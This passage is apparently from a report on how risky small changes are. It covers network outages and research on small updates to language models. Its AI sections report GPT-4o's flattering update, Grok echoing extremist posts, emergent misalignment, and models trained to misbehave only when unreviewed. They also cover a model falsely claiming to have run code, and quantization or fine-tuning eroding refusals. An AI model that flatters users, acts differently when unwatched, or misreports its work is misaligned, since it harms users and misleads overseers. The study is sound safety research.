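Planners could also point to at least 68 earlier installations of the same Juniper devices without any problems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground* (2026). But a device installed in Amarillo, Texas, about three weeks earlier, presumably one of the 68, also malfunctioned that day. Afterwards the FAA disabled the multicast feature on roughly 60 similar routers as a precaution. If many of them had the feature on, the earlier installations had gone well only because no faulty line or other trigger had exposed the problem.

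In July 2022 the Canadian telephone company Rogers was on the sixth of seven phases of an upgrade to its core network. Rogers had rated the project as high-risk, but MobileSyrup's *July 2022 Rogers outage caused by human error, prolonged by management 'deficiencies'* (2024) reports an independent review's finding that a risk algorithm reduced the rating to "low" after the first five phases succeeded. The change then no longer needed laboratory tests or approval from more senior staff. During the sixth phase, staff tidying up files deleted a filter that limited how much routing information reached the core. The core equipment had no overload limit of its own, and it crashed.

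All of Rogers' services failed, including those its engineers needed to repair the network, and the engineers took about 14 hours to find the root cause. Rogers told the regulator that it had over 10.2 million wireless users, according to MobileSyrup's *Rogers responds to CRTC questions over outage, will split network* (2022). The fault came from a deletion, a kind of error that the 5ESS study's method could hardly detect.

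Five successes in a row are weak evidence of safety. A procedure that fails 45% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). By the same reasoning, 68 successes are consistent with a failure rate of about 4%, which is high for equipment that can disrupt a national airspace. Both calculations assume that the next change resembles the earlier ones. Rogers' sixth phase included a deletion that went wrong, and the El Dorado installation had a faulty line, so the earlier successes were even weaker evidence.

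In 2009, a replacement router with one routing error in its configuration blocked three-quarters of the IP routes on the FAA's network, according to eWeek's *FAA Issues Post-Mortem Report on Flight-Plan System Failure*. Staff noticed the problem within eight minutes of starting work but had trouble isolating it, partly because the alarms for overloaded processors did not go off.

### Software services

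CrowdStrike's security software runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can crash the whole computer. The company frequently sends out small content files with new rules for detecting attacks, separately from updates to the program that reads them. According to its August 2024 root-cause analysis, a type of rule introduced that February defined 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for months because every rule of that type had a wildcard in the last field, which accepts any value, so the program never looked the value up.

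On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a file containing a rule that specified a value for field 21. Its program tried to read the twenty-first item in a list of 20 and crashed Windows. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers failed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that crashed on startup often could not receive the correction, and somebody had to restart each of them in a special mode and delete the file by hand.

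The rule had passed an automated validator, which wrongly assumed that the program would supply all 21 values. CrowdStrike had also stress-tested the new type of rule in March, and several earlier rules of that type had worked in live use. Customers who chose to run an older version of the program as a precaution were not protected, because the content files went to every version at once.

In Cloudflare's outage of November 18, 2025 the code that failed was not part of the change at all. Cloudflare carries traffic for a large number of websites and uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each visitor is a person or a bot. The model needs a file that lists its features, the traits on which it bases a prediction. A database query rebuilt that file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent the result to every machine in its network. Cloudflare (2025) published the query:

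```
SELECT name, type FROM system.columns
WHERE table = 'http_requests_features' order by name;
```

The query asked for the columns of a table without naming the database that held it. This had never mattered, because the account that ran the query could see the columns in only one database. At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare engineers changed the database permissions so that accounts could also see the columns of the underlying copy of the table, which they could already access. The query then returned the columns of both copies, and the feature file grew past the 200 features for which the traffic software had reserved memory. Cloudflare normally used about 60. According to its report, the file doubled in size, which would not take 60 past 200, and the report does not explain the difference.

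The software checked the file against the limit, but its programmers had assumed the file would never exceed it, so the program stopped instead of falling back on the previous file. Visitors to Cloudflare customers' websites saw error pages. On an older version of the software, every visitor got a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked likely bots turned away real people. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and everything was working by 17:06.

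Cloudflare was introducing the permission change to one part of the database at a time. Each new file was good or bad depending on which part had answered the query, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. This made the fault harder to diagnose, and engineers at first suspected an attack. Each file still went to the whole network within minutes. Releasing a change in stages offers little protection if its effects spread faster than the release.

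In January 2026 Cloudflare broke some customers' connections without returning any wrong information. Its service 1.1.1.1 answers DNS queries, which convert a website's name into a numerical address. The answer sometimes includes an alias, known as a CNAME record, followed by the address of the name to which the alias points. A simplified answer looks like this:

```
www.example.com   CNAME   web.example.net
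web.example.net   A       192.0.2.10
```

An update intended to save memory in Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1 public resolver changed the order of the records in its answers, so that the alias could come after the address. Most programs ignore the order, but some read the answer once from top to bottom. Such a program first looks for `www.example.com`, skips the address because it belongs to a different name, then finds the alias and reaches the end without an address. In *What came first*, Neuteboom traces the problem to the 40-year-old protocol, which is ambiguous about the correct order. Cloudflare reversed the release the same day, according to its status notice, *Global Issues with 1.1.1.1 public resolver* (2026). A test that compared the records in the old and new answers as sets would have found no difference.

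### Deployed AI models

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users. The update was small only in the sense that OpenAI expected its effects to be subtle, and for that reason the company did not announce it in advance. OpenAI has not published how many parameters changed or by how much. One of the adjustments added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI concluded that the new signals had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The company wrote that the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that this behaviour raised concerns about users' mental health and emotional dependence on the model.

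The update had passed its automated evaluations, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for flattery and decided that the positive results outweighed the testers' impressions. The user trial was a weak safeguard because it measured much the same thing that the new reward signal encouraged, and people are likely to give good ratings to a model that flatters them.

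In May 2025 somebody changed the instructions for Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, without changing the model's parameters. The new instructions directed the bot that replies to users' posts to give a particular answer on a political topic, and it began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its usual review of instruction changes. The company promised to publish its instructions, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

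Two months later, an update to the code that feeds the same bot caused it to use outdated instructions for 16 hours. The instructions told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and that it should reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. When users posted extremist material, the bot echoed it, and some of its replies praised Hitler. In its apology, xAI attributed the failure to these lines and said that the underlying model was not at fault. The company had identified the lines by removing them and testing the results, which it could have done before release. The apology did not mention any behavioural test that the update had passed. Measured by parameter distance, both Grok changes had a size of zero.

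### Mechanisms that recur

In several of these incidents, a system relied on an old value or behavior that nobody had recorded as a requirement. Cloudflare's query depended on what an account was allowed to see, and some DNS programs depended on the order of records. CrowdStrike's program worked only as long as the last field held a wildcard, and the safety rating for MCAS was based partly on a limit that Boeing had since raised. In most cases the dependent part was outside the change, so a reviewer could have read every altered line without seeing it. The developers at Research In Motion overlooked similar dependencies. To find such a dependency, a reviewer has to search for whatever uses the altered value.

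When a system has a fixed limit, the effect of a change can jump suddenly. Cloudflare's feature file could have grown from 60 entries to 200 without anyone noticing, and the next entry would have stopped the software. Its engineers could not have predicted the outage from smaller increases, because those had no effect. Removing limits does not solve the problem, since Rogers lost its network partly because its core equipment had no limit. A reviewer needs to know what happens when a system reaches its limit and whether anyone has tested it.

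The other two mechanisms concern how a change is released, and they often occur together. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both released software in stages but sent data files everywhere at once. They did this because attackers change their methods quickly, and a detection rule that takes a week to reach customers protects them poorly. But the companies had come to use the distinction between code and data in place of a judgement about risk. A data file that a program reads in the kernel, or on every machine in a network, can stop that program just as an edit to its code can. The same is true of the instructions given to a chatbot, which look like ordinary text and may get a lighter review than a software release.

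### Staged release as a response

After a second global outage on December 5, 2025, which began with a setting in its configuration system, Cloudflare started a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small", which it announced in 2026 that it had completed. Most of its internal configuration changes now go out gradually, as its software releases already did. A new system, Snapstone, packages a configuration change, sends it to a small part of the network, monitors health metrics and automatically reverses the change if they worsen. Teams can use it for any kind of setting or data file, including the kinds that caused both outages.

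Cloudflare also changed how its software handles a bad file. The software now keeps using its last good configuration where possible. Otherwise it either runs with reduced functions or refuses traffic, whichever engineers chose in advance. Some services now run as separate copies for different groups of customers. For Workers, Cloudflare's system for running customers' programs, updates reach free customers first. The company triggered this process more than 50 times in one week for Workers alone, which suggests that gradual releases can still be frequent. It has also written coding rules, including one against the shortcut that made the traffic software stop in November, and AI reviewers flag code that breaks them.

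Of the four parts of change risk, staged release reduces the reach of a mistake and the time until somebody reverses it, but not the probability of making one. If CrowdStrike had sent its July file to 1% of the affected computers and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Cloudflare expects that a repeat of its November change would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before its system detected the problem. Cloudflare built that system, but its forecast is plausible because error pages are easy to count and appear within minutes.

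Staged release is much less effective when the harm is slow, rare or invisible to the operator. The 737 MAX flew commercially for more than a year before the first crash, because the danger appeared only when a sensor failed. The 68 installations before El Dorado were in effect a staged release, and they continued because the results showed no problem. A DNS service that returns complete answers in an unexpected order may look healthy to its operator while programs elsewhere fail. OpenAI's trial on a small group of users was also a staged release, but the measure it relied on made a worse model look better. A team therefore has to decide before the first stage what it will measure and for how long, which is harder when it doesn't know what kind of harm to expect.

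### Why the cases give no rate

This section includes only small changes that had bad outcomes. A small change that does no harm seldom produces a public report. Cloudflare published a detailed account of one faulty feature file, but a query that runs every five minutes produces about 105,000 files a year, and nobody writes about the ones that work. Because these incidents leave out the successful changes, they can't be used to calculate an error rate like the 5ESS figure for one-line changes.

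Even a complete list of incidents would be misleading without a count of all the changes made. Suppose an organisation makes 9,500 small changes a year, each with a 1% chance of causing an incident, and 500 large ones, each with a 10% chance. It should expect 95 incidents from the small changes and 50 from the large ones. About two-thirds of the incidents would come from small changes, although each large change is ten times as likely to cause one.

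In the case of the ground stop, the failure rate depends heavily on which changes are counted. L3Harris told lawmakers that 69 of its upgraded routers were operational. The rate is about 1.4% if El Dorado was the only failure among them and 2.9% if Amarillo also counts. L3Harris prefers to include similar upgrades at thousands of sites over the years, which would put the rate below one in a thousand. The devices that share the Juniper design are a better basis for predicting how the next installation will go, but one or two failures are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

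Public reports also come from parties with an interest in how the cause is described. L3Harris asked the router's manufacturer for a software change, HPE pointed to the configuration, and Duffy used the failure to support a request for $50 billion to replace ageing equipment. Each party treated a different cause as decisive, and that choice affects whether the change counts as small. The change is small if described as replacing one device, but larger if described as connecting a new type of device, through a faulty line, to an old network that could not handle its messages.

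One case is enough to refute a rule that every change below a certain size is safe. Estimating how often such a rule would fail requires complete records, such as Prime Video's, which also include the commits that did no harm.

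## Experiments on learned models: how much behaviour a small update can change

Incident reports rarely give the size of a model update, and OpenAI's account of its withdrawn GPT-4o update did not. In a laboratory, researchers can choose the size, build a second update of the same size, and put the same questions to both models. These experiments show that two updates of the same size can have vastly different effects. Size still predicts the effect in some experiments, mainly those where researchers vary only how far the parameters move.

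### One parameter among billions

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that setting a single parameter, which they call a "super weight", to zero can destroy a language model's ability to write text. Doing so raised the model's perplexity about a thousandfold and cut its accuracy on test questions to the level of guessing. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text, and a perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among 10 equally likely pieces.

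According to Apple's summary of its research, Llama-7B has one "super weight" among its 7 billion parameters and produces nothing meaningful without it. Removing thousands of other unusually large parameters, including some larger than the super weight, made the output only slightly worse. Both of the usual size measures, the number of parameters changed and the parameter distance, wrongly rank the second change as the bigger one. Its parameter distance is greater because setting a parameter to zero moves it by its full value.

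The super weight matters because it sits in an early layer and produces one very large internal signal. This signal passes through all the later layers almost unchanged and keeps the probability of common words such as "the" low. Without it, those words become far more likely, and words that carry meaning become less likely.

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the removal in five models, using the positions that Yu and colleagues had published, and perplexity rose sharply in all five. In OLMo-7B it rose from 9.59 to 42,024, although the model still answered 60.5% of a set of four-option science questions correctly, down from 73.3%. In five other models, they removed the parameters with the largest values and saw no measurable effect. Those models may have no super weights, or may have them elsewhere, since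 Yu and colleagues identify super weights by the signal they produce, not by their size.

Training only the 4,096 largest parameters in OLMo-1B and freezing the rest cut its accuracy on the science questions from 60.65% to 26.3%, about what guessing would give. Training 4,096 randomly chosen parameters in the layers where super weights occur raised accuracy to 64.18%. Counting trained parameters therefore can't distinguish the update that harmed the model from the one that improved it.

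Larger components can differ just as much in how they affect behaviour. Mixture-of-experts models send each piece of text through a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025), removing a handful of particular experts made Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1 produce repetitive text and left them unable to reason. Removing three other experts from one model raised its perplexity only from 8.70 to 8.71.

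Most random damage is much milder, and the amount of random damage is a fair guide to the risk. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) found that one random hardware error during a model's calculations caused abnormal behaviour in 21.7% of runs, and eight errors did so in 85.6%. This is almost exactly the 1 − 0.783⁸ ≈ 86% expected if each error independently had a 21.7% chance of causing abnormal behaviour. Those errors did not change the stored parameters. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) tested changes to stored parameters and found that flipping two random bits of a parameter rather than one bit lowered a model's average score over 13 benchmarks from 63.97 to 61.92.

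Unlike a random change, training moves the parameters in a direction (a particular pattern of increases and decreases) that changes the model's output on the training examples. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) compared moves of the same size in different directions. Most directions were safe, but a short move in the worst one rapidly degraded every capability tested. The next section explains this using the mathematics of curvature.

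### Low-rank updates and thirteen trained numbers

Developers often fine-tune a large model without training most of its parameters. The commonest method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. The parameters of one layer form a table W with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes this table and trains two thin ones, A with d rows and r columns, and B with r rows and k columns. Their product has the same shape as W, and the method adds it on:

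W′ = W + AB

The number r is the rank of the update. At rank 1, A is a single column and B a single row, so every entry of the update is one number from A multiplied by one from B. If A contains 1, 2 and 3, and B contains 10, 20 and 30, the update is:

```
10  20  30
20  40  60
30  60  90
```

An update can alter more numbers than it trains. In one case, training six numbers altered nine parameters. A rank-1 update to a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns trains 8,192 numbers and alters 16.8 million, about 2,000 times as many. A limit on "parameters changed" is therefore unclear unless it specifies whether it counts trained numbers or altered ones.

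*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains only a few numbers and uses fixed random tables to spread them over all the model's layers. Training 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average over six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all 7.6 billion parameters gave 55.2%, so the 13 numbers produced about two-thirds of the gain. That share is approximate because the scores for the original and fully trained models come from an earlier paper. The headline result, a rise from 76% to 91% on grade-school problems, is less certain. The same table lists the original model at 88.2% on that test, which would make the gain less than four points.

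The result depended on the training method as well as on how many numbers were trained. Morris and colleagues got 91% by training 13 numbers with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. When they trained the same 13 numbers on worked solutions, the model reached only 83%, and matching the reinforcement-learning results this way took updates 100 to 1,000 times larger. They suggest that a model learning from worked solutions has to absorb many irrelevant details of the text, whereas a reward carries little information besides whether the answer was right.

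### Behaviour that a model already has

Thirteen numbers can't encode much mathematics, so most of the skill must already have been in the model. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) distinguishes eliciting a capability that a model already has from teaching it a new one. Eliciting may take very little data and computation. Before training, the two cases can look identical on a test, because a model that has a capability but never displays it scores the same as one that lacks it.

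Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, turned this difference into an experiment. They train a model on examples of a behaviour but update only a random fraction p of the trainable parameters. Another model then scores how strongly the behaviour appears, and they divide by the score from training all of them:

recovered share = score with fraction p ÷ score with 100%

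A value near 1 means that the small update worked as well as the full one.

One of their models, Gemma3-27b-it, tends to express apparent distress after several turns of conversation. Training 5% of the parameters on examples of distress brought it out about as strongly as training all of them. The researchers also trained Gemma on two behaviours they had no reason to think it had, answering English questions in Greek and mentioning birds in almost every sentence. Bringing out either one required training at least 25% of the parameters. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an earlier large search had found prompts that made the model claim to have run code when it had not, but none that made it lash out or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters trained, the recovered share was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

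These comparisons leave open whether Greek, birds and anger are harder to learn with few parameters. Kane and colleagues ran a cleaner test that kept the behaviour the same and varied the model. They trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave in a particular way, such as leaving out obvious risks, only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review the replies. Each was paired with a control that never misbehaved. They then trained both models in each pair on the same 450 examples with the same 5% limit, and in all five pairs the model with the hidden behaviour ended up showing it more strongly. Before this training, the researchers had tried ten ways of prompting the models to reveal the hidden behaviour, and none revealed a difference between the models in a pair.

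Reviewers could not adopt 5% as a general threshold. In another experiment in the same paper, recovering Gemma's distress took 15% to 25%. One of the five hidden behaviours, leaving tasks unfinished, was hard to bring out at 5% even in the model that had it. Kane and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how often the method raises false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour.

For the two larger models, the percentages also refer to the LoRA tables A and B, not the whole model. If those tables held 1% as many numbers as the model, 5% of them would equal only 0.05% of the model, but the update would still reach much of it. In the usual LoRA set-up, one of the two tables starts at zero, and a row or column of W stays unchanged only if none of its r numbers in that table changes. With rank 16 and a random 5% of entries free to change, about 56% of the rows (1 − 0.95¹⁶) would change.

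A limit on trained parameters therefore does much more to stop an update from teaching the model new behaviours than to stop it from bringing out existing ones. This gives poor protection, because the model may already have the behaviours that worry a safety reviewer. A team that approves small updates with little scrutiny is in effect assuming that its tests have already found everything the model is prone to do.

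### Narrow training data and broad changes

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour far outside the subject of the training examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with undisclosed security holes and found that it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists some of these answers, including suggestions of violence as a way to make money quickly and arguments for eradicating humanity.

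*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not arise when Betley and colleagues trained on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational. The model in the second case still learned from insecure code, so the apparent purpose of the code made the difference. These controls matter more for measuring updates than the harmful answers do, because neither the number of examples nor the number of trained parameters would have distinguished the harmful update from the harmless ones.

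Later that year Turner, Soligo and colleagues obtained the effect with a single rank-1 update. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by training on risky financial advice. Their set-up multiplies the rank-1 update by 256, so a small number of trained parameters need not mean a small parameter distance. They also found that an apparent recovery from misalignment depended largely on answer length. After the model was trained on risky advice, about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to restore it, and a second round of risky advice had no effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the quick recovery largely disappeared, and the second round made the model misaligned again.

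Emergent misalignment is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters. They trained each model on secure code and, separately, on insecure code, to distinguish the effect of the insecure code from that of fine-tuning in general. In one test the models completed the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, and described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both above 200 billion parameters, showed the effect in both training runs. Three more models showed it in one run, and seven in neither.

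This study also contains some of the best evidence that the size of an update matters. With the data fixed, training less produced less harm. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and cutting it to 3% of its usual value for GPT-4o removed 76.5% of the misalignment, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task. The number of steps also mattered. After 8 of about 40 steps, one run of DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task and still behaved normally on other questions. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as safe when they found no statistically significant difference from the version trained on secure code, so some harm too small for their test to detect could remain.

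Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on 13 harmful data sets. For 12 of the sets they also trained on the same prompts with harmless answers, keeping the rank, the learning rate and the random seed the same. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, and expressed each change as a share of the room left to get worse:

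shift = (new rate − old rate) ÷ (1 − old rate)

A model that misbehaved on 10% of questions before training and 55% afterwards has a shift of 0.45 ÷ 0.90 = 0.5. The harmless data sets gave shifts near zero. The harmful ones, used with the same recipe on each model, gave an average shift of 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 in Llama-3.3-70B, 0.079 in Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B.

Ministral-3-14B also lost nearly seven percentage points on general capability tests, so part of its shift may be ordinary damage. Qwen3.8-27B's result may be near zero because, with its unusual design, LoRA reached the attention mechanism in only 16 of 64 layers. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B are the newest models in the group, but two models are weak evidence that newer models resist the effect. Gemma-4-31B also shifted by 0.425 in deception, despite its low average. Domingues and colleagues found no clear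 link between a model's size and its shift. Schreiber and Goldstein did find one, but it depends heavily on models larger than any that Domingues and colleagues tested.

The format of the training data also matters. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) put harmful training sets into another format without changing the content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into computer code. This reduced the resulting misalignment by 52.5% on average. They could also use the original model's internal representations to predict which questions would get the worst answers after training. The closer a question was to the training examples, the worse the answer tended to be (the average rank correlation with distance was −0.73). The medical and financial data sets resemble ordinary requests for advice, which may be why they have stronger effects than insecure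 code.

### Changing nearly every parameter

Quantization, by contrast, alters nearly all of a model's parameters. Developers use it to store each parameter in fewer bits so that the model fits on a phone or laptop. A 4-bit version rounds each parameter to one of 16 values, which are chosen separately for each small group of parameters. A rule that counts altered parameters would treat quantization as one of the largest changes a developer can make.

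Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, often changes the model's behaviour little. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) compared 51 combinations of six models and several formats, and measured how often each refused harmful requests. In the 22 versions that used four of the higher-precision formats of GGUF, a file type popular for local use, the refusal rate changed by at most 2.73 percentage points. But in nine other versions, refusal fell by between 12 and 68 points while general quality held steady or improved, so a check of quality alone would have missed the drop. Seven of the nine were among the 11 versions made with AWQ or GPTQ, two popular methods of 4-bit compression. The largest drop was in a GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B, where refusal fell by 68.18 points while a standard measure of text quality rose by 8.49.

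Kadadekar's results could mean that any disturbance of that size weakens refusal, or that particular patterns of rounding do. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, separated the two explanations. For two small models, Kaya recorded the error that rounding added to every parameter and built other versions with errors of the same size in a different pattern. Some shuffled the real errors, some used random noise, and one reversed the sign of every error. By parameter distance, all of these updates are as large as the real one. The table shows how each changed the share of test requests that the model went along with, in percentage points:

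| Change to the parameters | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit rounding | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| 4-bit rounding, default method | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Same errors with signs reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Random errors of the same size, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| 4-bit rounding, AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| 4-bit rounding, GGUF (Q4_K_M) | −1.2 | +2.5 |

The two columns come from different tests, in which most of the requests were harmful. The default rounding made Qwen give harmful answers more often and Llama less often. Llama also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, so it had not become better at telling the two apart. Random errors of the same size had no consistent effect, but a single draw could have a large one. The effects of the six draws for Llama ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points.

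Kaya then scaled the real error up and down while keeping its pattern. The effect grew almost in proportion to the error's size, and at half the real size Llama complied 5.8 points less often. Parameter distance therefore helps predict the size of the effect along one fixed direction, but it cannot rank two updates in different directions. The half-size error also changed Llama's predictions of ordinary text so little that a routine quality check would probably miss it.

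Another model judged most of the answers, and it probably undercounted harm. On the test behind Qwen's 6.2 points, the shift was 19.4 points by Kaya's own labels, with an uncertainty range of 6.0 to 33.4. The two studies also disagree about Llama-3.2-3B compressed with GPTQ, which refused 20.91 points less often in Kadadekar's tests but complied 5.2 points less often in Kaya's. The studies used different test requests and made their compressed copies separately, and either difference could explain the conflict. Knowing a copy's compression format and number of bits is evidently not enough to predict how it will behave.

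In one of Kaya's tests, the 8-bit versions reproduced the original model's reply word for word on only 7% to 35% of requests, and the verdict on whether the model had complied changed for 3% to 10% of requests. The verdict changes went both ways and nearly cancelled out. Many answers can therefore change while the rate of harm stays the same, and a safety test needs a harmless change of this kind for comparison.

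### Extreme data and ordinary updates

Most of these experimenters chose harmful training data and then looked for harm, which can show what is possible but is a poor way to learn how common it is. The choice of questions can inflate the results too. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that Betley and colleagues picked their eight main questions after seeing which ones gave interesting answers. About 20% of the answers to those eight were misaligned, compared with 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. A short list of questions can also miss an effect. Across the eight models that Domingues and colleagues tested, training on insecure code produced an average score of zero on the original eight questions, but the longer test found a shift of 0.18 in discrimination.

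Most of the models are small by current standards, because researchers need access to the parameters and have to pay for hundreds of training runs. Kaya used models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and the compression studies used none above the 7-billion class. If Schreiber and Goldstein are right that larger models are more susceptible to emergent misalignment, experiments on small models would understate the danger for the largest ones.

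Training on harmless data is closer to an ordinary update, and the evidence from it is mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein saw some loss of alignment even after training on secure code, and they cite a 2025 study by Rim and colleagues in which harmless fine-tuning alone raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in one class of models. Domingues and colleagues ran twelve harmless controls on each of eight models, and the models' behaviour hardly changed. Even if none of those 96 updates had caused harm, the result would be consistent with a failure rate of about 3%, just as the 68 installations before El Dorado were consistent with about 4%. At a 3% rate, a company that ships 50 updates a year should expect one or two bad ones.

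## What mathematics says about the size of a change and its effect

The experiments leave open whether a better-chosen size limit would work, but mathematics shows that no limit on size alone can guarantee that a change is safe. Size combined with certain facts about the system can give a guarantee, and the proofs show which facts a reviewer would need.

### Why size alone gives no bound

Take a function that ignores its input and returns zero, and add one line to it:

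```
  def answer(x):
+     task()
      return 0
```

Suppose a one-line change adds a call to `task`, which calculates something and has no other visible effect. The old and new versions behave alike if `task` eventually finishes, and differ if it runs forever. A procedure that could decide whether any two programs behave alike could therefore decide whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no such procedure exists. The diff is one line long whatever `task` does, so its length doesn't show whether the program's behaviour has changed. People can still prove that two particular versions behave alike, and some tools do this routinely, but no tool can succeed on every pair.

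A neural network performs a fixed number of steps, so it always finishes. The trouble with measuring its updates is that many different sets of parameters produce the same behaviour. Consider a network with one input, x, and two hidden units, which are the intermediate values it calculates on the way to its output:

output = 3 · max(0, x) + 5 · max(0, −2x)

The function max(0, ·), called ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Take a network with two ReLU units that computes 3·max(0, x) + 5·max(0, −2x). Its four parameters are the weights going into the units, 1 and −2, and the weights coming out, 3 and 5. Swapping the two units changes the parameter list from (1, −2, 3, 5) to (−2, 1, 5, 3), a distance of √26, or about 5.1. The output is the same for every x because the order of a sum doesn't matter. The units of any hidden layer can be reordered this way, so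 a large network's parameters can change by a large distance without changing any of its outputs.

The reverse problem is worse for a reviewer, because the same update can have very different effects on two networks that no user could tell apart. Suppose we keep only the first unit, 3 · max(0, x), then multiply its incoming weight by 100 and divide its outgoing weight by 100. The result, 0.03 · max(0, 100x), is the same function. If we now add 0.1 to the outgoing weight of each version, then for x = 1 the output of the original rises from 3 to 3.1, and the output of the rescaled version rises from 3 to 13, an increase a hundred times as large.

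### Sensitivity and curvature

For small updates, calculus shows what else matters. Let L be any smooth measure of bad behaviour, such as a model's average error on requests it ought to refuse. If the parameters θ change by an update u, then

L(θ + u) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀu + ½ uᵀHu

Here g is the gradient, which lists how fast L changes as each parameter changes, and H is the curvature matrix, which describes how fast the gradient changes. The term gᵀu scales in proportion to the update's size and changes sign if the update reverses, while ½uᵀHu scales with the square of the update's size and keeps its sign.

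At a point where L is as low as it can locally be, the gradient is zero and only the curvature term remains. Compare two updates of length 0.1, one in a direction with curvature 100 and the other in a direction with curvature 0.01:

½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5
½ × 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.00005

The updates have the same parameter distance, and one does 10,000 times as much damage as the other.

Curvature also explains why random changes tend to have little effect. Suppose a model has a million parameters, with curvature 100 in ten directions and 0.01 in all the others. A random update spreads its length almost evenly over all the directions, so its expected effect depends on the average curvature, about 0.011. A random update of length 0.1 then raises the loss by about 0.000055 on average, compared with 0.5 for an update of the same length in the worst direction. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape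 in Large Language Models* found the same pattern in real models.

The gradient term fits Kaya's rounding errors better, because reversing the sign of the errors reversed the sign of their effect, and the effect grew almost in proportion to the size of the errors. The gradient of a model's refusal rate can be nonzero after training, because training doesn't necessarily bring that rate to a minimum or maximum. But the reversed errors had smaller effects than the originals, so the gradient can't be the whole explanation.

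The formula holds only for small updates, which excludes setting a super weight to zero. The full curvature matrix is also impractically large, with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion parameters. Finding every dangerous direction in advance is far harder than checking one proposed update. Developers can calculate the curvature along that update with roughly as much computation as a few training steps, and the result is much more useful than the update's length.

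### Updates that turn towards danger

Fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens a model's refusals. This is surprising if safety depends on a few sharply curved directions among billions, because fine-tuning for an unrelated task should then miss them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that an update can miss these sensitive directions at the start and turn towards them during training.

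They define a safety skill by a set of ideal answers, and measure the loss of that skill as the fall in the average log-probability that the model gives to those answers. They assume that the original model already matches the ideal, though a weaker assumption will do. The gradient of the safety loss is then zero at the start, and its curvature determines the damage. Their theory applies when three conditions hold:

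1. Nearly all the curvature of the safety loss lies in a small number of directions.
2. The gradient of the fine-tuning loss has almost no component in those directions at the start.
3. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path of training towards them.

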